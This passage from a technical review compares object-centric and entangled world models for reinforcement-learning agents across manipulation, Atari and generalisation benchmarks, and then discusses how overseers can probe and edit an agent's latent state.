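On the odd-one-out tasks, SOLD averages 74.6%, DreamerV3 33.1% and TD-MPC2 17.3%. About four fifths of SOLD's lead over DreamerV3 comes from the two reaching tasks, in which the arm has to find the right object but doesn't have to move it. SOLD's lead at picking up the object is uncertain, because the standard deviation is 25 points for SOLD and 36 for DreamerV3.

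SOLD also has the higher average on the four red-target tasks, 89.4% against 81.7% for DreamerV3, but only because of the search for the reddest object, which is another comparison. On the other three, DreamerV3 averages 93.7% and SOLD 88.8%. SOLD probably does better on comparisons because an attention layer can compare any two slots using the same weights, whereas an entangled agent has to extract the comparison from one block of numbers that mixes the colours of several objects.

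COMET, the tree-search agent, shows a similar pattern. On eight tasks, with three seeds each, Vakhitov and colleagues compared it with several object-centric agents and with UniZero, an entangled tree-search agent whose training procedure COMET follows. COMET learned fastest and finished highest on the two tasks that require comparing objects. In one, the agent must move to the object that differs from the rest in colour or shape. The other is harder because every wrong object shares either its colour or its shape with the right one. SOLD is a background planner and COMET searches at decision time, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the kind of planning.

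Vakhitov and colleagues put the scores from all eight tasks on a common scale and found that COMET had the highest average early in training. They don't claim that it kept this lead later. In a shooting game where nearly every object matters, COMET did about as well as the other agents.

### Pushing, gripping and lifting

In the table above, DreamerV3 beats SOLD by 14 points at pushing the red block and by 11 at picking it up. COMET had no advantage at lifting a block with a simulated arm and did only moderately well at pushing a cube. Its slots merged the cube with the background, which may partly explain these results. But OCDreamer, an object-centric version of Dreamer, did better on both tasks with the same encoders, so the merging can't fully explain them.

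Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested a related agent, ObjectZero. They built it on the code of EfficientZeroV2, an entangled agent, and replaced the image encoder and the prediction networks with object-centric ones. Over three seeds, ObjectZero and EfficientZeroV2 did about equally well at lifting a block and at touching a target with a robot finger. ObjectZero did slightly better than DreamerV3 at lifting.

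DLPWM, the particle model, had the most trouble. Ferraro and colleagues first checked the quality of its images on a task in which an arm lifts a cube. On SSIM, a measure of image similarity where 1 is a perfect match, DLPWM's reconstructions scored 0.976 and DreamerV3's scored 0.979. DLPWM did better on a second measure, which estimates how different two images look to a person, and the two models tied when predicting 15 steps ahead. From these scores alone, one would expect DLPWM to control the arm about as well as DreamerV3.

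DLPWM's policies earned less reward than DreamerV3's. They learned to reach the cube within the first 100,000 steps but then struggled to grasp and lift it. Ferraro and colleagues tried two networks for combining the particles, and both had the same problem.

They then examined 39 moments of contact between the arm and an object, taken from 10 episodes. The numbers that describe an object's position, size and appearance started changing up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was only close, although they should change only when the arm touches the object. In the tabletop example, this would be like the cube's stored position drifting from 2 to 2.3 while the gripper was still approaching. A policy that closes the gripper when the stored gap is small enough would then close it at the wrong moment.

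This drift is a plausible cause of the failure, but Ferraro and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They suggest removing the drift by giving the policy a running average of each object's numbers alongside the current ones, but they did not test whether removing it improves grasping. They also trained with only two seeds.

Object-centric agents don't always do worse than entangled ones on tasks that involve contact. Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA on a 2D task with simple coloured shapes, in which the agent pushes a square to a goal. STICA succeeded 33.3% of the time and DreamerV3 15.6%. *Slot-MPC* also reports gains in simulated robot manipulation. Its agent learns from a limited set of recordings and starts each search from a policy trained on a few expert demonstrations. *Slot-MPC* attributes part of its gain in planning speed to its smaller state, which contains 99% fewer numbers than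 DINO-WM's image features.

Better encoders might also reduce the losses. Nazirjonov and colleagues saved one slot encoder at several stages of its training, then trained the same kind of world model on each version. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, the agent's success rate had a correlation of 0.96 with how well the slots separated the objects. The benefit levelled off once the slots were good, and it levelled off early on a task with a cube. Neither task tests whether good slots would fix DLPWM's drift near contact.

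### Finding a target among obstacles

Nishimoto and Matsubara ran their main tests in Safety Gym, a set of simulated 3D tasks in which the agent sees through its own camera. In the goal tasks, a simple robot or a car drives to a green area. In the button tasks, it must press the green button among yellow ones while other obstacles move around. Level 2 has more objects than level 1. Each agent had 100,000 steps of experience, and the scores are averages over three runs. TWM is the entangled agent that STICA was developed from.

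| Task | TWM | DreamerV3 | STICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, goal, level 1 | 9.89 | 19.13 | 13.63 |
| Robot, goal, level 2 | 8.87 | 13.64 | 13.64 |
| Robot, button, level 1 | 2.79 | 4.01 | 11.52 |
| Robot, button, level 2 | 0.23 | 4.16 | 5.97 |
| Car, goal, level 1 | 16.89 | 16.32 | 17.09 |
| Car, goal, level 2 | 17.25 | 15.30 | 18.27 |
| Car, button, level 1 | 3.79 | 5.20 | 9.65 |
| Car, button, level 2 | 7.40 | 3.87 | 9.25 |

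STICA scored 13.63 on PointGoal1, well below DreamerV3's 19.13. Nishimoto and Matsubara suggest that an entangled state is sufficient there because the scene contains fewer and less varied objects. On the other goal tasks, STICA matched or slightly outperformed DreamerV3. Its large gains were on the button tasks, where the agent has to tell the right button from others that differ only in colour.

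The main result is a normalised mean of 5.49 for STICA and 4.06 for DreamerV3, a lead of 35%. Nishimoto and Matsubara calculated these means by dividing each score by PPO's and averaging the results, which favours STICA. PPO scored 5.00 on PointGoal1, so each point by which STICA trailed DreamerV3 there counts as only a fifth of a point. On the level 1 button task with the car, PPO scored 0.95, so each point by which STICA led counts as slightly more than one. Without this division, the averages are 12.38 and 10.20, a lead of 21%.

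Safety Gym also records a cost when an agent does something unsafe, such as running into an obstacle. Nishimoto and Matsubara left the costs out because they were studying performance, so we can't tell from their scores whether an agent that represents obstacles separately hits fewer of them. An overseer worried about a vase would want to know something close to this.

### Small objects on busy screens

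Zhang and colleagues evaluated OC-STORM on Atari 100k, a standard benchmark of 26 video games in which the agent gets only 100,000 steps of practice per game. They used five seeds and converted each game score to a human-normalised one:

(agent − random play) / (human − random play).

OC-STORM averaged 134.8%, compared with 114.2% for STORM, the entangled agent it extends, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the human reference scores 100%. Adding object representations to DreamerV3 also raised its average, from 106.6% to 119.4%.

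Nearly all of OC-STORM's gain came from the 13 games in which the segmentation network can reliably find every object that matters. In those games it averaged 186.2%, against 147.7% for STORM. In the other 13, the two scored almost the same, at 83.4% and 80.8%. Some of those games have identical objects or open spaces, which OC-STORM's object vectors handle poorly.

The mean also depends heavily on one game, Krull. Random play scores 1,598 there and the human reference is 2,666, so OC-STORM's 9,715 normalizes to 760% and STORM's 6,522 to 461%. Spread over 26 games, that 299-point difference adds 11.5 points to OC-STORM's lead in the mean, more than half of the total 20.6. Without Krull, the lead in the games with reliable detection shrinks from 38.5 points to about 17. The median over all games barely changes, from 42.5% for STORM to 43.8% for OC-STORM.

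Finding objects more accurately didn't necessarily help the agent. SAM2 does better than Cutie on video segmentation tests, yet the agent averaged only 124.6% with SAM2's object vectors. Zhang and colleagues think these vectors lose information about position because they were originally meant for classifying objects. When the agent received object outlines instead of vectors, it averaged 107.2%, below plain STORM.

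Atari screens are simple enough for an entangled model to reconstruct almost perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents on boss fights from *Hollow Knight*, whose screens are far more cluttered. After about three hours of play, OC-STORM won 48% of its fights against the boss Mage Lord and STORM won 5%, averaged over three seeds. OC-STORM also won more often than STORM against two other bosses and equally often against a fourth. Against God Tamer, OC-STORM earned more reward but won only 55% of fights, while STORM won 70%. Neither agent beat the hardest boss within the normal training budget.

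### Which part of the agent benefits?

Each of these agents differs from its entangled counterparts in several ways. An *ablation* removes one part of an agent to measure what that part contributes.

Mosbach and colleagues replaced SOLD's slots with an ordinary image encoder that produces a single vector of 512 numbers. To compensate, they enlarged the remaining networks, which brought this version to about 60 million parameters instead of 12 million. Its average success fell from 89.4% to 55.1% on the red-target tasks and from 74.6% to 6.9% on the odd-one-out tasks. But DreamerV3, which also has no slots, did much better than this version on both sets. The rest of SOLD was designed to work on slots, so without them it is probably a poor example of an entangled agent, and the ablation exaggerates how much slots add.

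STICA's ablation is more informative because STICA needs no pretraining and the ablation starts from TWM, a working entangled agent. Nishimoto and Matsubara added the new parts step by step on the two level 1 button tasks. Giving TWM an object-centric world model while keeping its original policy and value networks improved performance only marginally. Replacing those networks with transformers that read the slots improved it noticeably. The separate background vector brought a small further improvement, and the relevance scores, which focus the policy and value networks on certain objects, brought a large one.

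So most of the benefit came from how the agent used the objects to choose and evaluate actions, at least on two tasks where STICA did well. An experiment without a world model also suggests this. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) trained a policy to imitate demonstrations and changed only the image encoder. The policy succeeded 55.0% of the time with object-centric input, 32.6% with one vector for the whole image, and 31.7% with a grid of 16 vectors.

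How best to build such a policy is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tried one based on attention, roughly like STICA's, and found that in Pong it learned to return the ball but was slow to learn to score. OC-STORM uses a plain network instead.

The small effect of the world model in STICA's ablation is fairly good news for an overseer, since dividing the predictions into objects did not make the agent worse. But it also gives developers little reason to divide them, because they could keep the world model entangled and still get most of the benefit by feeding objects to the policy.

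### How fair are the comparisons?

The choice of tasks favours object-centric agents. Mosbach and colleagues designed the tasks for their agent, SOLD, around objects, and five of COMET's eight tasks come from a benchmark made for object-centric agents. SOLD also succeeded every time at pressing a button and hammering a nail, two tasks from an established robotics benchmark. On two further tasks without obvious objects, balancing a pole and spinning an object with a finger, it scored 497 and 645 out of 1,000. Mosbach and colleagues don't report other agents' scores on these four tasks, so the results show that SOLD can learn them but not whether slots help.

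Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA on three tasks from the benchmark used for COMET. They left out the two comparison tasks, which they considered a poor match for their relevance scores. COMET uses their scores and did best on those two tasks, so the omission may have hidden a strength of STICA rather than a weakness.

Many object-centric agents also get a head start from pretrained encoders. SOLD's encoder trains on about a million images, ten times the total experience STICA gets. Mosbach and colleagues count these images when they compare learning speed, and report that SOLD still learned faster than DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on all but the easiest task. COMET's encoders train on between 300,000 and a million images, which makes its early lead hard to interpret. Some of these encoders also build on DINO, a large vision network already trained on a huge collection of photographs. DINO-WM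 uses similar features without slots, and in the tests of Causal-JEPA described earlier, it was slightly better than the slot-based model at pushing a T-shaped block.

OC-STORM has an advantage over STORM because a person marks the important objects in a handful of frames, which tells the agent what to look at. This takes little work, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to explaining the rules to a new player. The choice of objects also affects performance. In tests where the agent saw only the marked objects, leaving out the one it controlled caused a large drop in performance, while marking the brick wall in Breakout may have made things worse.

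Object-centric agents can need more compute to train. With three objects, OC-STORM took 6.3 hours to train on an Atari game, while STORM took 3.7. STICA takes about five days to train for 100,000 steps on one high-end graphics processor. In both SOLD and ObjectZero, the compute needed to model interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of slots. But the object-centric agents were no larger than the DreamerV3 models they beat. SOLD was compared with a version of the same size, and STICA, with 35 million parameters, was compared with one of 50 million. TD-MPC2 had only 5 million in both comparisons, the size its developers recommend for single tasks.

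The entangled agents in these comparisons are also not the newest. DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, STORM and TWM all date from 2023. Nishimoto and Matsubara mention TWISTER, an entangled transformer model from 2025, but do not test against it. On Atari 100k, the entangled agents DIAMOND and Δ-IRIS (an improved version of IRIS), both from 2024, average 145.9% and 138.3%, compared with 134.8% for OC-STORM. Both need far more computing time. On one graphics processor, DIAMOND takes about 2.9 days and Δ-IRIS about 1.0, compared with 0.2 for OC-STORM.

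The same entangled agent can get very different scores. DreamerV3's developers reported 128.2% on Atari 100k, while Zhang and colleagues measured 106.6% with a lighter configuration. This 21.6-point gap is larger than the 20.6 points STORM gained from objects. Comparing STORM with OC-STORM is still useful because both ran in the same configuration, but comparisons between agents from different groups are much weaker evidence.

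### The price by type of task

| Type of task | Effect of object structure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an object by comparing it with others | Large gain | SOLD and COMET, three seeds each |
| Finding a target among similar objects | Moderate to large gain | STICA's button tasks, three runs |
| Reaching a clearly marked target | Anything from a small gain to a clear loss | SOLD's red-target reaching task, STICA's goal tasks |
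| Gripping and lifting | Mostly a tie or a loss, and failure in one case | SOLD, COMET, ObjectZero, DLPWM |
| Video games with objects that a segmenter can track | Gain, very uneven across games | OC-STORM, five seeds |
| Other video games | Almost none | OC-STORM, five seeds |

The gains in the first two rows are large enough that the object-centric agents would still lead after correcting for a good deal of unfairness in the comparisons. DreamerV3 reached the odd one out in 14.6% of attempts and SOLD in 91.8%, a gap too large to be luck even with only three seeds. Pretraining could explain part of the gap, but SOLD's pretraining didn't give it a similar lead at pushing the red block. Differences of a few points, as in most of STICA's goal tasks, could easily disappear with more seeds or a newer baseline.

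A robot working near a vase would spend much of its time gripping and moving things, which is where object-centric agents have their worst results. On SOLD's red-block tasks, object-centric structure lowered success rates by 11 to 14 points, and DLPWM's policies barely learned to lift. ObjectZero tied with EfficientZeroV2, which suggests that such losses are avoidable, but that comparison covers only one lifting task with a single cube.

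## Does structure help in new situations, and does it scale?

Suppose someone adds a second cube to the table, so that the gripper is at 1, the cubes are at 2 and 3, and the vase is at 4. A push now moves everything, because each object touches the next. An agent that has learned "a pushed object moves whatever it touches" can predict this even if it has never seen two cubes. An agent with an entangled state has learned how one mixture of three positions changes, and its training may not determine what it predicts when there is a fourth.

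Object-centric models can reuse the same rule for many objects, which is the main reason to expect them to cope better with new situations. If one rule covers every cube, extra cubes need no new learning. New combinations of properties should be easier too, an ability researchers call *compositional generalisation*. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 kinds of object, and so 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 ways to fill three places on a table. An agent that treats colour and shape separately could learn all twenty properties from a tiny fraction of those scenes.

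Object-centric structure helps with new objects only if the encoder gives each one its own slot and the objects behave like those seen in training.

### More objects and new combinations

In 2023 Jaesik Yoon and colleagues tested pretrained slots in agents that had no world model. The slots helped mostly on tasks that depend on relations between objects, according to *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026).

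FIOC-WM, which Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025) introduced in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, builds the idea of a shared rule into a world model. Each object i has a constant part c(i), such as its colour or mass, and a changing part d(i), such as its position and speed. Leaving out random noise, the changing part follows

next d(i) = f_self(d(i), c(i), action) + Σ f_inter(d(i), d(j), c(j)),

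where the sum runs over the objects j that interact with object i at that moment. All objects share the same two functions, so another cube adds terms to the sum but no new parameters. FIOC-WM finds the objects by applying Slot Attention to features from a pretrained vision network, usually DINOv2. Its policy has two levels. The upper level picks two objects that should interact next, such as the robot arm and a kettle, and the lower level chooses the movements.

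Feng, Lippe and Magliacane trained agents on simulated robot-arm tasks with three objects, then tested them with six and eight:

| Agent | 3 objects | 6 objects | 8 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 96% | 54% | 44% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 62% | 53% |
| EIT | 94% | 77% | 62% |
| FIOC-WM | 93% | 81% | 70% |

The entangled agents are slightly better with three objects and much worse with eight. But EIT, an object-centric agent without a world model, keeps a good part of the advantage, so some of the benefit probably comes from giving objects to the policy, whether or not the agent also predicts them. FIOC-WM also gets some help from its designers, who set the number of slots to the number of objects plus two.

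Other tests changed the objects' properties or combined familiar skills:

| What changed | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | EIT | FIOC-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, pushing and switching | 90% | 95% | 92% | 91% |
| Colour and size of a peach to grasp | 62% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| Properties of household objects | 59% | 69% | 73% | 76% |
| Three blocks to push instead of two | 81% | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| Seven household objects instead of five | 58% | 63% | 65% | 70% |
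| Pushing and switching in one task | 66% | 65% | 73% | 81% |
| New sequence of kitchen steps | 59% | 62% | 65% | 73% |

FIOC-WM has the highest average in every row except the first, where TD-MPC2 leads. Many of the gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, which reach 18 points. Only the pushing and switching tests were fully new to the agents. In the others, the agents could practise for 200,000 to a million steps after the change.

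A lead in a new situation may also just carry over from the old one. On the household tasks, FIOC-WM was already 16 points ahead of DreamerV3 before anything changed, and its lead was 12 points with seven objects. The block-pushing task is better evidence, because FIOC-WM trailed DreamerV3 by 3 points with two blocks and led by 5 with three.

### Better perception or better control?

FIOC-WM differs from DreamerV3 in how it sees, how it predicts and how it acts. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane removed parts of it on the household tasks to find out which matter:

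| Version of FIOC-WM | Familiar task | Seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81% | 70% |
| No separation of constant and changing properties | 77% | 64% |
| Every object interacts with every other | 63% | 52% |
| No upper level in the policy | 58% | 42% |

Learning which objects interact raises FIOC-WM's score by 18 points on both the familiar task and the one with seven objects, so it helps no more in new situations than in familiar ones. The two-level policy matters most. Without it, FIOC-WM scores lower than DreamerV3, which scored 65% on the familiar task and 58% with seven objects.

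Better visual features explain less of the lead. Replacing raw pixels with DINOv2 features raised DreamerV3's success on a familiar household task only from 65% to 69%, and lowered TD-MPC2's from 76% to 74%. However, Feng, Lippe and Magliacane tested this only on familiar tasks, and better features could matter more when objects look different.

Nazirjonov and colleagues used the same search method to compare a slot model built on pretrained features with DINO-WM, which uses similar features for each image patch, and LeWorldModel, which has no pretraining. When objects changed colour in the task with the T-shaped block, the slot model held up best, DINO-WM got moderately worse, and LeWorldModel's performance collapsed. In the task with a cube, the slot model and DINO-WM did about equally well under every change. Most of the robustness to new appearances therefore seems to come from the pretrained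 features.

All three models failed when the block was an L, a square or a bar instead of a T. A new shape changes where the block touches the pusher and how it turns, so what a model learned about pushing a T no longer applies, even if the model gives the new block its own slot.

Kapl and colleagues removed control altogether and tested only the representation. They trained networks to answer questions about computer-generated images of several objects, holding back 20% of the possible combinations of properties for the test. A network might see red cubes and blue spheres in training, for example, and then face a blue cube. The comparison was between DINOv2's 256 patch vectors and seven slots made from them. On CLEVRTex, a set of scenes with textured objects, the accuracy on unseen combinations was:

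| Combinations seen in training | Patches, small network | Slots, small network | Patches, large network | Slots, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots help a lot when the network that reads them is small. On one set of images, a larger network does better with patches if the training data are varied, and equally well with either when few combinations are available. On the other two sets, the larger network did between 3.5 points worse and 0.4 points better with slots. Training with slots also took fewer images. On one of these sets, patches did better than slots only with the larger network and all 40,000 training images.

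Even perfect perception doesn't guarantee generalisation, because the network that uses the objects has to generalise too. Kapl and colleagues gave one network the true properties of every object in place of an image. On CLEVRTex, it answered nearly every question about new combinations after training on 80% of all combinations, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%.

### How many slots?

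Slots need more compute than the single vector in TD-MPC2 but less than the patches in DINO-WM. With one slot per object, a kitchen with 100 objects has 4,950 pairs to model, while 256 image patches have 32,640. Seven slots have only 21 pairs.

Accuracy is a bigger worry. In a simple 2D world, FIOC-WM's error in identifying which objects interact (normalised, where 0 is perfect) rose from 0.09 with three objects to 0.27 with nine. Most encoders also need someone to choose the number of slots in advance, which is difficult if a robot will work in rooms nobody has seen.

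In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate demonstrations, with no world model, and varied the number of slots that a frozen encoder produced. With ten slots, the policy succeeded 76% of the time in familiar simulated scenes and 46% when extra objects cluttered the table. With four, success in clutter fell to 34%, because the extra objects shared slots with the gripper or the target. With twenty, it rose to 60%, but success in familiar scenes dropped to about 61%. The encoder then probably split single objects into parts, and the policy had more slots to sort through. No number of slots was best for both kinds of scene, and an overseer faces the same trade-off between merged and split objects.

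Chapin and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on four tasks, such as stacking bowls in a pan and putting a screwdriver in a drawer. With new textures or extra objects, policies using DINOv2 patches succeeded 7% of the time. Policies using slots succeeded 28% of the time, and pretraining the slot encoder on robot videos raised this to 41%. This is encouraging because the scenes were real and the patch and slot policies used the same vision network. But each condition had only 12 attempts per task, and even the best policy failed more than half the time, which is far from useful. In cluttered simulated scenes, the slot encoder without robot videos did worse than the patches, succeeding 21% of the time against 39%.

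### Would a pretrained segmenter do the job?

Discovering objects without labels is hard in cluttered photographs. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025), in *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, credit the recent success of object-centric models in real-world scenes to features from pretrained networks such as DINO. But an object-centric model that depends on a large pretrained network could instead use one that already outlines objects, such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM).

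*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that separating objects with a segmenter and encoding each one individually works significantly better than slots for classifying images in unfamiliar settings. It did not test agent control. A related paper, *Rethinking Object-Centric Representations in the Era of Foundational Segmentation Models*, argues that finding objects is no longer the main obstacle and that researchers should study whether separating them improves generalisation.

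The evidence from robots is mixed. *Composing Pre-Trained Object-Centric Representations for Robotics From "What" and "Where" Foundation Models* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2024) uses SAM because unsupervised segmenters typically need a large set of images from each new environment. The system gives the policy each object's position as well as its appearance. Chapin and colleagues also combined SAM with DINOv2, but their robot failed to learn. They had withheld the objects' positions from this version, which they admit severely hampered it. They also found that the object outlines were unstable over time and slow to compute, and including positions wouldn't solve either problem.

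Segmenters may well replace slot learning for finding objects, but they don't predict what the objects will do. An agent still needs a transition model alongside the segmenter, as in OC-STORM.

### Objects without slots

A serious argument against building in objects is that a large enough network with enough data might learn them anyway, because recognising which pixels belong together helps it predict images. Slots would then help mainly when data or computing power is scarce, and could become a restriction when both are plentiful. The results from Kapl and colleagues fit this view, since patches caught up with slots once the data were varied and the network was larger.

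Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for such learned structure directly. They trained a probe to decide whether two image patches, with feature vectors x and y, belong to the same object. It calculates

σ((W₁x) · (W₂y) + b),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b is a learned number and σ squeezes the result into a probability. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on the large version of DINOv2, which has no slots. It reached only 76.3% on MAE, a network trained to fill in missing pixels, so the information depends on the training method as well as on the architecture.

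DINOv2 appears to use this information too. When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the features that the probe reads, a standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. They caution that they have not established a causal link between this structure and performance on other tasks. The structure also did not become steadily clearer with model size, as the probe's accuracy was 86.7% on the smallest DINOv2, 90.2% on the large one and 88.8% on the giant one.

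The learned objects are also less distinct than good slots. In a test image with several red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 told identical cars apart, but later layers grouped them together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that a probe's signal that two patches belong to the same object weakens as the patches get farther apart. The signal is also weaker for large objects and for neighbours of the same kind. Two vases side by side would be a difficult case for an overseer who wants to know which one is about to fall.

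*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines slots with a large entangled network. It divides the features of V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video network, into slots that stay the same over time and masks that show where each slot's content is. When the vase slides from 4 to 5, its slot stays unchanged and its mask moves. For 10 frames of 256 patches, with 1,000 numbers per patch, the original features take 2,560,000 numbers. Eight slots take 8,000 and their masks 20,480, about 90 times fewer in total. The planner scores a future by how far each mask would have to move to match the goal image. An ordinary patch-by-patch comparison can give the same score to a vase slightly out of place and one far away, if neither overlaps its goal.

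Wen and colleagues report better planning in six flat environments and on four robot-arm tasks. Their slots still need not match whole objects.

Testing the scale argument would require giving slot-based and entangled agents the same large budget of data and computing power. The study by Kapl and colleagues comes closest. On the easiest version of one image set, patches needed 1.5 times the computing power to match slots, and with three times as much they finished 3.5 points ahead. On the hardest version, patches did not overtake slots even with three times the computing power. But this comparison leaves out the slot encoder's extra training, the vision networks were small, and no agent had to act. FIOC-WM trained in at most nine hours on at most six graphics cards, so its lead over DreamerV3 is weak evidence about models the size of Dreamer 4 or V-JEPA 2.

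## What can be read from each kind of model's internal state?

However well an agent performs, an overseer still has to find out what its latent state contains about the vase. With an entangled model, the usual tool is a linear probe. If h is the list of numbers in the latent state, the probe estimates a quantity as

w · h + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training examples whose correct answers somebody already knows. Researchers usually grade a probe on new examples with

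R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. Suppose the vase is at 4, 4, 5 and 5 in four test images. The average is 4.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 1. A probe that predicts 4.1, 3.9, 4.9 and 5.1 has squared errors that add up to 0.04, so its R² is 0.96. A probe that predicts 5, 5, 4 and 4 has an R² of −3, which is worse than predicting 4.5 every time.

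### Decoding and use

A high R² shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the encoder copies the vase's position into one number in the latent state, and the transition model multiplies that number by zero. A probe would read the position perfectly, but the imagined rollouts would be the same whatever that number was.

A probe can also get an object's position right by relying on something correlated with it. If the vase always stood two positions ahead of the cube in the probe's training examples, the probe could read the cube's position and add 2. It would then give the wrong answer as soon as somebody moved the vase.

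To test for use, researchers change the state and look at what happens to the predictions. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did both kinds of test on IRIS and DIAMOND. The probes used 10,000 frames each from the Atari games Breakout and Pong, with the correct positions taken from the emulator's memory. These are the R² values for Breakout, each from the layer where the probe worked best:

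| Source of the numbers | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, small neural network as probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, small neural network as probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

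The near-perfect values for the paddle and the score are weak evidence about the world models, because a probe on the raw pixels does just as well. The results for the ball are more informative. Its horizontal position is fairly easy to read, but an R² of 0.58 for its vertical position means the typical error is about 65% of that position's standard deviation. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear probes reached 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

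In DIAMOND, how well a linear probe works depends heavily on the layer. Linear probes for the ball's horizontal position scored 0.81 at the network's narrowest layer and −0.27 at a later one, where a small neural network scored 0.91. An overseer who had tried only a linear probe at the later layer would have wrongly concluded that DIAMOND did not represent the ball's position.

For the second test, Zhang shifted IRIS's hidden state h along the probe's direction w (scaled to length 1), giving h + α × w, and measured how much the predicted next tokens changed. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. A shift along the paddle's direction had roughly 16 times the effect of an equal shift along the ball's.

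Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these directions. The evidence is suggestive, but the test measures only how much the predictions change. It does not check, for example, whether a shift that should move the ball three pixels to the right moves the predicted ball there. A large enough shift in an arbitrary direction would probably disturb the predictions too. Zhang calls the method coarse and notes that both games are two-dimensional.

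### Reading imagined states

Zhang's probes read states that the models had computed from real frames. An overseer who wants a warning has to read imagined states, and a probe that works on states computed from real frames may fail on imagined ones.

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a small environment to show the difference. A geometric shape appears on top of random video, at a random position in every frame, and the agent's actions change its colour, shape and size. Probes read these properties from the latent state immediately after encoding and again after 15 imagined steps. DreamerV3 encoded the shape's position almost perfectly, although no model could predict where it would appear next. But information about the type of shape, which DreamerV3 could have predicted, collapsed during the rollout.

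In *STARWM*, the system of that name kept colour, shape and size almost intact over the same 15 steps. It sends only selected regions of the image into the part that makes predictions. The environment's random backgrounds and lack of reward suit this design, so the result is stronger evidence of how much a rollout can lose than of which model is better in general.

### Correcting an entangled state

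If a probe shows that the state encodes the vase in the wrong place, an overseer may want to correct the state. People sometimes call this correcting the model's beliefs, where "beliefs" means only what the state encodes about the situation. The most thorough test so far is *RolloutFaith*, which edited DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on three tasks: the survival game Crafter, the platform game CoinRun, and Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole.

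In each trial, the model first saw real frames and made four predictions without help. An editor then changed its internal activations while it made the next prediction, and the model continued alone for eight more steps. An unedited copy ran with the same actions and random noise, so any difference came from the edit. The trials covered 229 moments from 133 episodes and game levels.

Ten editors had to work out a correction from a small set of training examples. One of them inverts a probe: it calculates how the state would have to change for the probe to give the right answer. Others add an average correction, or learn which few directions in the state to adjust. As a reference, the researchers also replaced the model's activation with the one it computes from the real observation. The table shows the gains in accuracy over the unedited copy, in percentage points:

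| Model and task | Reference, edited step | Reference, next eight steps | Best of ten editors, next eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.2 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
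| STORM, Cartpole | 12.1 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The reference improved later predictions in all nine combinations and beat the best editor in eight. Seven of those eight leads remained clear after a statistical correction for nine comparisons, but the result for STORM on Crafter was inconclusive. In the ninth combination, DreamerV3 on Cartpole, the best editor beat the reference under every random seed, though the researchers could not tell which feature of the state it used.

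In one CoinRun case, the reference raised STORM's terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4% at the edited step, but the gain had shrunk eight steps later, when accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it. The researchers picked this case because the effect was easy to see, and its gains are about four times the average for STORM on CoinRun. But the average gain from the reference also shrank over the eight steps in five of the nine combinations.

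Being able to read a quantity did not mean being able to correct it. Averaged over the eight later steps, the editor that inverts a probe clearly improved accuracy only for STORM on Crafter, and changed it by no more than about 0.2 points in the other eight combinations of model and task. Some editors changed the state in a useful direction but by far too little, and others changed it in the wrong direction. Of the 90 pairings of an editor with a model and task, 25 helped on the examples used to tune them but did harm on new ones. The editors had only 15 to 36 training events per task, so more data might make them much better.

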